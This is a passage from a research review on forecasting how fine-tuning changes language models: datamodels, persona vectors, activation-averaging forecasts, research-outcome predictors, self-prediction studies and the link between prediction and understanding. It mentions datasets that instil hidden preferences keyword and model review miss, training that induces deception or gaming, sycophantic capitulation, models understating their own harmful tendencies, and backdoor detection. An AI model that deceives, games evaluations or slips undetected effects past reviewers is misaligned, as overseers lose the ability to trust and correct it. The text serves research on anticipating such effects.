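| Leading language models shown results from weaker models | 0.72–0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol given the four signals | 0.785 |
| The four-signal formula | 0.801 |

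The simple baseline r beat every language model that forecast without extra help, but it would be useless for choosing between datasets because it gives the same forecast for each one. When Chen and colleagues looked at one kind of misbehaviour at a time, the baseline's AUROC was therefore exactly 0.5, while the full formula scored about 0.79. For a fixed dataset, inspecting the data did not improve the ranking of models and kinds of misbehaviour. Chen and colleagues describe their forecaster as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is, with only a weak correction for the particular model.

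The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Unlike AUROC, it penalises probabilities that are too high or too low. The formula scored 0.134. Forecasting the overall rate of 22% every time would have scored about 0.173. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals, scored 0.206, worse than that constant forecast, although it ranked the cases almost as well as the formula did.

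The formula is a correlation learned from past runs and should not be read as a mechanism. Taken literally, the minus sign before c would mean that data encouraging deception more coherently are less likely to make a model deceptive. Chen and colleagues attribute the sign to the overlap between c and h, since h is the largest of the c scores. Their forecasts were just as accurate when the weights on both were required to be zero or positive.

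The correlation carried over to stronger models and new datasets, so it applies beyond the runs in which it was found. But every run used 1,000 examples and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning or a much larger dataset would be a harder test. The two versions of the insecure-code data, with and without the security class, would also be a good test. The assistant's code is equally flawed in both, so a forecast based only on the flaws would be the same for each.

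### What the multiple-choice labels leave out

Chen and colleagues measured each kind of misbehaviour with 200 multiple-choice questions. In one, a student wants to improve a paper on climate change and says that the number of relevant references will determine how useful the advice was. The bad answer is to add as many references as possible, relevant or not. A model counts as having changed if it picks such answers more often after training and the increase is both statistically reliable and larger than harmless training usually causes.

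Choosing among four written answers is different from conversation, where a model has to come up with the bad advice itself. A reliable shift can also be very small, but leaving out the smallest shifts did not make the forecasts less accurate, so the main result does not depend on them.

To test whether the forecasts carry over to ordinary conversation, Chen and colleagues used them to remove suspicious examples from a set of real training conversations. All four models they compared misbehaved slightly less on the multiple-choice questions after training on the remaining examples than after training on the full set. For GPT-4.1, however, removing the same number of examples at random reduced misbehaviour even more. They also had another model hold long conversations with GPT-4.1 and rated GPT-4.1's behaviour from 1 to 10, where higher is more concerning. It scored 2.91 after training on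 the filtered data and 2.95 after training on all of it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The forecasts may therefore predict a model's answers to these questions well without predicting well how people will find it to behave.

### The effect of removing training examples

Developers choose their datasets deliberately, so patterns across past runs can be misleading. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the data at random. Ilyas and colleagues did this in 2022 with datamodels, which predict a network's output on a given input from which examples were in its training set.

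To fit a datamodel, they trained a very large number of networks on random subsets of the same training set and recorded each network's output on the chosen input. They then fitted the formula

f(S) ≈ w₀ + Σ wᵢ · 1[i is in S],

where S is the subset, f(S) is the output of a network trained on it, and the term for example i counts only if S contains that example. The weight wᵢ estimates how much example i raises or lowers the output. Suppose the output is a network's margin in favour of calling a photograph a boat, and the margin is 2. If the weights of 40 training photographs add up to 3, the datamodel predicts that a network trained without them will no longer call it a boat. Researchers can check this by training one.

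Because the subsets are random, the weights estimate the effects of the training data, not just correlations with it. This puts them on the intervention rung of Pearl's ladder of causation. But the weights don't explain how the network uses the examples, and the formula assumes that the examples' effects are additive.

Two identical photographs show where this can go wrong. Suppose the output is 1 if the training set contains at least one of them and 0 otherwise, and each subset includes each photograph with a probability of one half. The best fit is then

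f = 0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂,

where each x is 1 if that photograph is present. From a training set with both photographs, the datamodel predicts that removing one will lower the output by 0.5, but it actually makes no difference. It correctly predicts a fall of 1 if both go. A researcher who knew that either photograph was enough would get both cases right.

Training so many networks is impractical for large models. A later method, TRAK, estimates similar weights from the gradients of a few trained networks. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites newer work that models how parts of the training data interact, which could help with cases like the duplicate photographs.

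Accurate forecasts for more random subsets would not show that a datamodel captures a mechanism, because those subsets come from the same distribution as the ones used to fit it. A more informative test would remove every example of one kind, which a random subset almost never does, or change the training method. A datamodel has no weight for an example outside its original training set, so it cannot predict what adding that example would do. Someone who knows why certain examples matter should be able to write a new one and predict its effect.

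### Forecasts that use internal states

Other methods inspect how a model represents the training data, so they need few past runs or none. Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey and others introduced one in 2025 that uses persona vectors. Their vector for sycophancy, like the refusal direction, is the difference between two averages of the model's internal states, one for sycophantic answers and one for non-sycophantic answers to the same questions. Adding this vector to the model's states makes the model more sycophantic, so its link to the behaviour is causal.

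To forecast the effect of a dataset, they compared the dataset's answers with the answers the model would have given to the same prompts. If the model's states for the dataset's answers lay further along the sycophancy vector than the states for its own answers, they expected training to make the model more sycophantic. This assumes that training moves the model's states in the direction of the answers it imitates. They tested this assumption by adding the vector to the model's states during training. The weights then changed less in that direction, and the finished model showed less of the trait once they stopped adding the vector. This is better evidence of a mechanism than a match between forecasts and results. The method would still miss any trait for which nobody has made a vector.

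Liu and colleagues tested persona vectors on a wider range of effects. They took values from the document in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave, and trained separate copies of four models on each of 49 values, using two training methods. Then they measured how each copy acted in situations where two values conflict. If a model's score for following a value was a before training and a′ afterwards, the effect on that value is

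G = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if the score rose, and (a′ − a)/a if it fell.

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 gives 0.5, since training closed half of the remaining gap. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives −0.5.

They then checked whether training on one value had more effect on another when the model represented the two similarly. For the best measures based on internal states, the rank correlation between similarity and effect was 0.45. For the similarity of the values' written descriptions, it was only 0.05. No similarity measure could exceed about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty.

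The gap between 0.45 and 0.05 overstates the benefit of reading internal states, because part of the improvement came from using examples of behaviour. When Liu and colleagues gave an ordinary text-comparison model examples of answers that followed or violated each value, it did much better than with descriptions alone, though not as well as the method that used internal states.

They also trained 64 copies of a Qwen model, each on a random set of six values. Models whose six values had more similar persona vectors stuck to those values better after someone inserted a contrary answer into the conversation. The correlation was 0.43, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.12 when similarity was measured using written descriptions.

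These forecasts may not depend on knowledge of the particular model. The pattern of similarities between values was much the same in all the models, with an average correlation of 0.84. Vectors from one model might therefore forecast the results of training another almost as well, just as Llama could learn to predict Qwen's reactions to edited prompts. Researchers could test this by finding pairs of values that one model represents similarly and another does not, then training both models on one value from each pair. If the training affects the other value only in the first model, the forecasts capture something about that model. If it has the same effect in both, they probably capture a general relationship between the values.

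### Imitating training without changing the weights

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to imitate the effect of training inside the untrained model. They tested this on datasets chosen so that reading the data would not reveal its effect. Some of these datasets, for example, make a model prefer pandas or Ronald Reagan, although people and language models had removed any text that seemed related to these subjects. Neither a keyword search nor a reading by GPT-4o detected the preferences.

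Their method runs the model on the training examples and averages its internal states at the last token of each one. It then adds this average to the model's states while the model answers a test question:

new state = old state + α × average state for the training data.

Here α controls how strongly the data influence the model. The whole process takes about a fifth as much computing time as real fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of times Qwen3-14B named each subject when asked for its favourite animal, place or leader.

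| Subject | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK are close. The forecast for Reagan has the right direction but badly underestimates the change. A forecast for a larger Qwen model was also much too low, predicting a 23.2% preference for pandas when training produced 63.4%. The forecast for New York has the wrong direction. Training on ordinary data also nearly eliminated the preference for New York, reducing it to 0.8%, so the drop may come from fine-tuning itself, whatever the dataset contains. Adding the average state for one dataset would not reproduce such an effect.

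Choosing α is another problem. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, but someone making a real forecast couldn't tell which result was best without knowing the outcome. In a separate test on unsafe answers, they reported the highest rate they found in that range as the forecast for each of two datasets. Someone who always chose the highest rate could never predict a fall, because the range includes an α of 0, which leaves the model unchanged.

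Unlike the four-signal formula, this method starts from a claim about what training does, namely that it shifts the model's states in roughly the direction of the data's average state. Researchers could test that claim by fine-tuning the model, measuring how its states move, and then subtracting the part of the movement in the predicted direction. If the preference for Reagan disappeared, the predicted direction would be right and only the predicted distance too small. If the preference remained, the close forecast for pandas would probably be due more to the choice of α than to an accurate account of how the model learns.

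## Can a predictor succeed everywhere while nobody understands the network?

TuneAhead forecast the results of most fine-tuning runs to within three points without explaining how any network works. Suppose a better forecaster could predict a network's behavior on every input, and after every internal change and every kind of training, also without explaining it. If understanding is just predictive success, anyone who used this forecaster would understand the network completely, even if they only typed in questions and read the answers. Some people conclude that prediction is not sufficient for understanding. Others doubt that it is necessary, since someone can know exactly how a system works and still be unable to say what it will do.

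### The lookup table

A table of stored results can give perfect predictions without anyone understanding the network. The network that adds three digits has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible inputs. An interchange intervention needs a base input and a source input, so there are 1,000 × 1,000, or a million, possible swaps at any one location. A computer could perform them all and store the outputs. Someone could then predict the result of every swap at that location by looking it up, without noticing that the network adds.

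The philosopher Ned Block used a similar table in 1981 to argue that a machine could converse like a person without being intelligent. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) recounts that Judea Pearl later faced the same objection to his "mini-Turing test", in which a machine receives a simple story and answers questions about what caused what. A table of all possible questions and answers would pass. Pearl replied that the table would need more entries than there are atoms in the universe, so a machine that passes must store its knowledge more compactly, for example as a causal diagram.

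Pearl is right about the size of the table for a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. So no real predictor of a language model is a table, but a more compact predictor might also lack understanding. In *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test*, Tiehen sets out the objection that a language model could pass the test without grasping interventions or counterfactuals. The argument from size also doesn't apply to the adding network, because its table is easy to make.

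A better reply is that the standard requires predictions about circumstances people have not yet tried. Whoever compiled the table tried every circumstance in it, so it contains records, not predictions. It has no row for what the network will do after further training. This reply fails if the compiler gives the table to a stranger, for whom every row is new. The stranger might recover a causal model by studying enough rows, much as Richens and Everitt recover one from an agent's decisions, but doesn't have that model before then.

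### Explanations shorter than what they explain

One way to exclude the table is to require that an explanation be much shorter than what it explains. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) credits the philosopher Wilkenfeld with a theory that understanding is the compression of information. In the adding network, the one sentence "this location holds x + y, and later layers add z" replaces the table's million rows.

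A short explanation can be false, as "the network sorts berries by size" is. Even a short and accurate one may not be enough for understanding, because engineers can train a small network to imitate a large one, and the result may be a hundredth of the size and just as hard to follow. Requiring explanations to be short would also exclude the ones ARC hopes to build, however good their estimates are, because they may be as large as the network.

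The length of an explanation also depends on what the reader already knows. The sentence about x + y is enough for people who can add, but anyone else would also need the addition table.

### Seeing consequences without exact calculation

In *A contextual approach to scientific understanding*, the philosophers de Regt and Dieks (2005) made understanding depend partly on the abilities of the people who use a theory. In the version in *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026), a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences without performing exact calculations. Scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an internally consistent explanation of it that agrees with the evidence and is based on an intelligible theory. On this account, accuracy is necessary for understanding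 but not sufficient, because the theory must also be intelligible to the scientists who use it.

Varma and colleagues' account of grokking passes this test. Anyone who follows the argument can see, without training a network, that stronger weight decay should not change which circuit the network ends up using. Someone who has only a lookup table can't reason this way and has to find the relevant row even to say whether a change will raise or lower the output.

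Astrophysicists have a similar problem when a simulated star behaves like a real one but they cannot see which of their assumptions produced which feature. De Regt and colleagues hold that astrophysicists understand a simulation once they recognise its characteristic consequences. Some do this by picturing how the star evolves, and others need a mathematical derivation. Anyone who has a network's weights is in the position of someone with a perfect simulation.

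De Regt and colleagues regard the criterion as one of several tests for intelligibility, sufficient but not necessary, and best suited to quantitative theories. Meeting it depends on skill, so an account of a network might be intelligible to one researcher and not to another, though this doesn't make intelligibility a matter of taste. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) adopts the criterion because people can apply it by looking at what scientists achieve, without inspecting their methods. For a network, one could give researchers an explanation and ask them to predict, without a computer, which way the output will move after an intervention they haven't seen.

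### Forecasters that give no reasons

Opaque models can already forecast the results of AI experiments. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 descriptions of two research ideas, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, and asked which had worked better. They fine-tuned it on 6,000 pairs from published papers and let it consult earlier literature. Every test pair included an idea published after GPT-4.1's original training data ended. On 1,585 such pairs, the fine-tuned model was right 77% of the time, compared with about 52% before fine-tuning.

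In a small comparison on 45 pairs about language processing, the system got 64.4% right, while the majority vote of five experts got 48.9%. When Wen and colleagues used hindsight to pick the best expert on each topic, those experts got 60%, only two pairs fewer than the system.

The model reached 77% accuracy when fine-tuned on the outcomes alone, but only about 48% when fine-tuned to write out its reasoning before answering. Wen and colleagues suspect that the reasoning was unsound, because GPT-4.1 had written it before it could do the task. They call their system a black box and say they cannot rule out that it relies on irrelevant features. They tested 289 possible shortcuts, such as a preference for more mathematical ideas. Accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the shortcut pointed to the right answer and 68.5% where it pointed to the wrong one, so most of these shortcuts could not alone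 account for much of the system's success.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much a proposed change would improve a model's training or use. They used 2,653 experiments from nine research settings. In five of the settings, they also tested Claude after showing it the results of earlier experiments from the same setting. This raised the average rank correlation between forecast and result in those five from 0.506 to 0.774.

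Claude also avoided a mistake that a nearest-neighbour method made about a proposed variant of Muon, a method for updating a network's weights. Similar proposals had usually helped in other settings, so the nearest-neighbour method forecast that the variant would reduce the error by 0.018. But this setting already used Muon, and the variant increased the error by 0.036. Claude, which had no earlier results to use, forecast an increase of 0.035. A person who made that forecast would probably have noticed that the setting already used Muon, but the forecast alone doesn't show whether Claude relied on that fact.

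### Reading the Tea Leaves, Again

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested whether language models can do what researchers do when they watch a training run and decide whether to stop it. The forecaster sees the first 20% of a run's curve, with the settings, a description and parts of the code, and predicts the rest at eight points. The benchmark contains 682 real runs. Its skill score compares each forecast with the assumption that the curve will stay where it is:

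S = 1 − (error of the forecast) / (error of repeating the last value).

A perfect forecast scores 1, repeating the last value scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. Zhao and colleagues take the geometric mean of the error ratios across runs. The table compares the best of 11 language models with methods that only fit a curve to the numbers.

| Kind of run | Best language model | Curve fitting |
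|---|---|---|
| First training on text | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs shared online by 184 authors | 0.31 | 0.07 |

A method that uses no information about the experiment does almost as well as the language models on the smooth curves in the first two rows. The language models' advantage is clearer in reinforcement learning, where the curves are noisy. Reading the description and code raised Claude Opus 5's score there from 0.33 to 0.43. The low scores in the last row seem to come largely from sparse and noisy records.

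No method reliably predicted that a run was about to fail. When one false alarm was allowed for every five healthy runs, the language models caught at most 36% of failures, even with all the information about the run. A simple predictor using statistics of the curve caught 41%.

Zhao and colleagues tested forecasters on small models that they had trained themselves. In half of the runs, a change to the code stopped the embeddings from learning, but only after the part of the training curve that the forecaster saw. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read descriptions of the runs and predicted which run in each pair would end with the lower error. Both were right on all 36 pairs, while picking the run that was ahead so far was right on 46%.

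However, all 36 pairs contain the same change, so the models only needed to predict that freezing part of a network would make it learn less well, which many people could have guessed. Estimating the size of the effect is harder, and GPT-5.6 Sol came close, forecasting an increase in error of 0.098 when the measured increase was 0.116.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish between describing a training method, implementing it and predicting how it will affect a run. They think the strongest models have some knowledge of the third kind, but it is patchy. Shown two finished curves and two sets of settings, the best models matched them correctly 82% to 86% of the time. But when Zhao and colleagues used the models' own forecasts to make the matches, the results were close to chance. A person who understood how the settings affect a run would probably use that knowledge in both tasks.

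If such forecasts became perfect, one could say that the forecaster understands training or that nobody does. Either way, the people who rely on it would not understand training, and they would have a second network to worry about. For a forecaster too, a good record on familiar cases is weak evidence about unfamiliar ones. One numerical predictor in the comparison had a skill of 0.79 when trained on other runs from the same series of experiments, and 0.28 when it was not.

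### Does a model know itself better than outsiders do?

A model might be its own best predictor. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 70B to predict features of its own answers, such as the second character of the animal it would name next in a list. They also trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On new tasks, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Binder and colleagues saw this as evidence of introspection.

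Their models had no such advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama scored 74.5% on itself, and GPT-4o scored 76.5% on Llama. The models also failed to predict features of longer answers, such as whether a film review they wrote would be positive. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts itself by working out its answer internally and then reading off the feature, which is hard to do for a whole review. If so, asking a model about itself is a way of running it, and nobody needs to learn why it answers as it does.

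A model's advantage in predicting its own outputs may not come from introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that a model may predict its own outputs better than another model's simply because the two models differ, for example in their training data. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work in which models were better at predicting models similar to themselves, but had no further advantage in predicting themselves. But *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained to explain their own internal processing explained it better than other models did, including more capable ones.

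Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether 12 models could predict their own tendencies, rather than single answers, on nine kinds of behaviour. For example, they measured how often a model gives up a correct answer under pressure in various academic subjects, then checked whether the model could predict in which subjects it does this most. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual behaviour.

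| Basis of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's account of itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's account of itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same questions, asked about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models' accounts of themselves, given the test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

So the models can apparently predict something about how AI systems behave but very little about how they differ from one another. The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was that, given only a description, it estimated its own rate of harmful behavior to be about 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general.

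These results are compatible with those of Binder and colleagues. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that while a model processes a prompt, its internal states represent its answer to that prompt, so fine-tuning can teach it to report features of the answer. But a rate across hundreds of prompts isn't represented in any single run. They also fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour, but this changed the behaviour, so the models' reports partly described how they had behaved before the fine-tuning. Someone deciding whether to trust a model usually needs the rates, and the model's own reports of them are no better than a generic answer.

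### Known rules, unpredictable results

The argument that understanding does not require successful prediction starts with systems whose rules are fully known. In John Conway's Game of Life, each square of an infinite grid is alive or dead. At every step, a live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead square comes alive if exactly three are. These rules are easy to learn, yet mathematicians have proved that no method can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out.

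A system is computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what happens at step 1,000 is to go through the steps before it. The 2022 essay *The limited upside of interpretability* applies this idea to AI. It quotes the ecologist Beckage and colleagues, who say that astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in millions of years without simulating the time between, but ecologists often have no such method for a forest. The essay argues that a future AI system interacting with the world will probably be irreducible in the same way. The quickest way to predict what the system does in a given environment would then be to run it there, and studying its internals would offer no shortcut.

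The Game of Life also shows that this argument doesn't rule out every prediction. A glider is a pattern of five live squares that moves one square diagonally every four steps. We can predict without running the game that, on an otherwise empty grid, it will have moved a million squares after four million steps. Statistical predictions can also be possible. Beckage and colleagues point out that physicists can describe a gas's temperature and pressure without tracking its molecules, and that ecologists may be able to forecast a forest's mix of species without knowing which tree will fill a particular gap.

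The essay accepts that such coarse predictions are possible but expects their scope to be limited. Commenters replied that these may be the predictions that matter. Nobody can predict the moves of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Knowing people's goals and habits likewise helps predict what they will do. The author agreed about people but answered that assumptions drawn from a model's internal data might not hold in an unfamiliar environment. Another commenter objected that hardly any science can guarantee its predictions in new conditions, yet chemistry does much better than ecology.

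Irreducibility is a more serious problem for some predictions than for others. A language model produces a token in a fixed number of steps, so a shortcut is of little use for predicting a single short answer. A shortcut would be more useful for an agent that works for weeks, because each action changes what the agent encounters next. But that is also where running the agent to see what happens is most dangerous. One commenter asked how anyone could find out by experiment whether a model is deceptive without giving it a chance to act on the deception.

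These cases show that a person can understand a system without predicting its every detail, but they are weaker evidence that someone can understand it without predicting anything. A person would fail de Regt's test if they had memorised Conway's rules but could say nothing about what any pattern would do, just as a researcher would if they had a network's weights but no account of them.

### Reliable forecasts without comprehension

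A company deciding whether to release a model may need a reliable forecast more than an explanation. Doctors prescribe some drugs because trials show they work, even though nobody knows how. Dimarco argues in *Wishful intelligibility, black boxes, and epidemiological explanation* that filling in the steps between a cause and its effect may even mislead scientists about how stable the cause is. Similarly, in CHIVE, a description of Gemma's internal states in terms of famous streamers led the predictor away from the real cause, which was in the prompt.

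This argument works only if the forecaster is reliable in the situations that matter and its users know that it is. The forecaster's reliability is hard to check for rare failures or deliberate attacks, just as the model's is.

Even a perfect forecaster answers only the questions people ask it. Pearl and Mackenzie's *The Book of Why* describes a hunter who plans a mammoth hunt by imagining different strategies and comparing their consequences. A forecaster could tell the hunter how each plan would turn out, but the hunter would still have to think of the plans. Someone checking a model for a backdoor could get the right answer about any of the 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens, but still wouldn't know which one to ask about. Knowing the mechanism can narrow the search. For example, Gurnee and colleagues noticed what the counting heads attend to, and so thought of inserting "@@".
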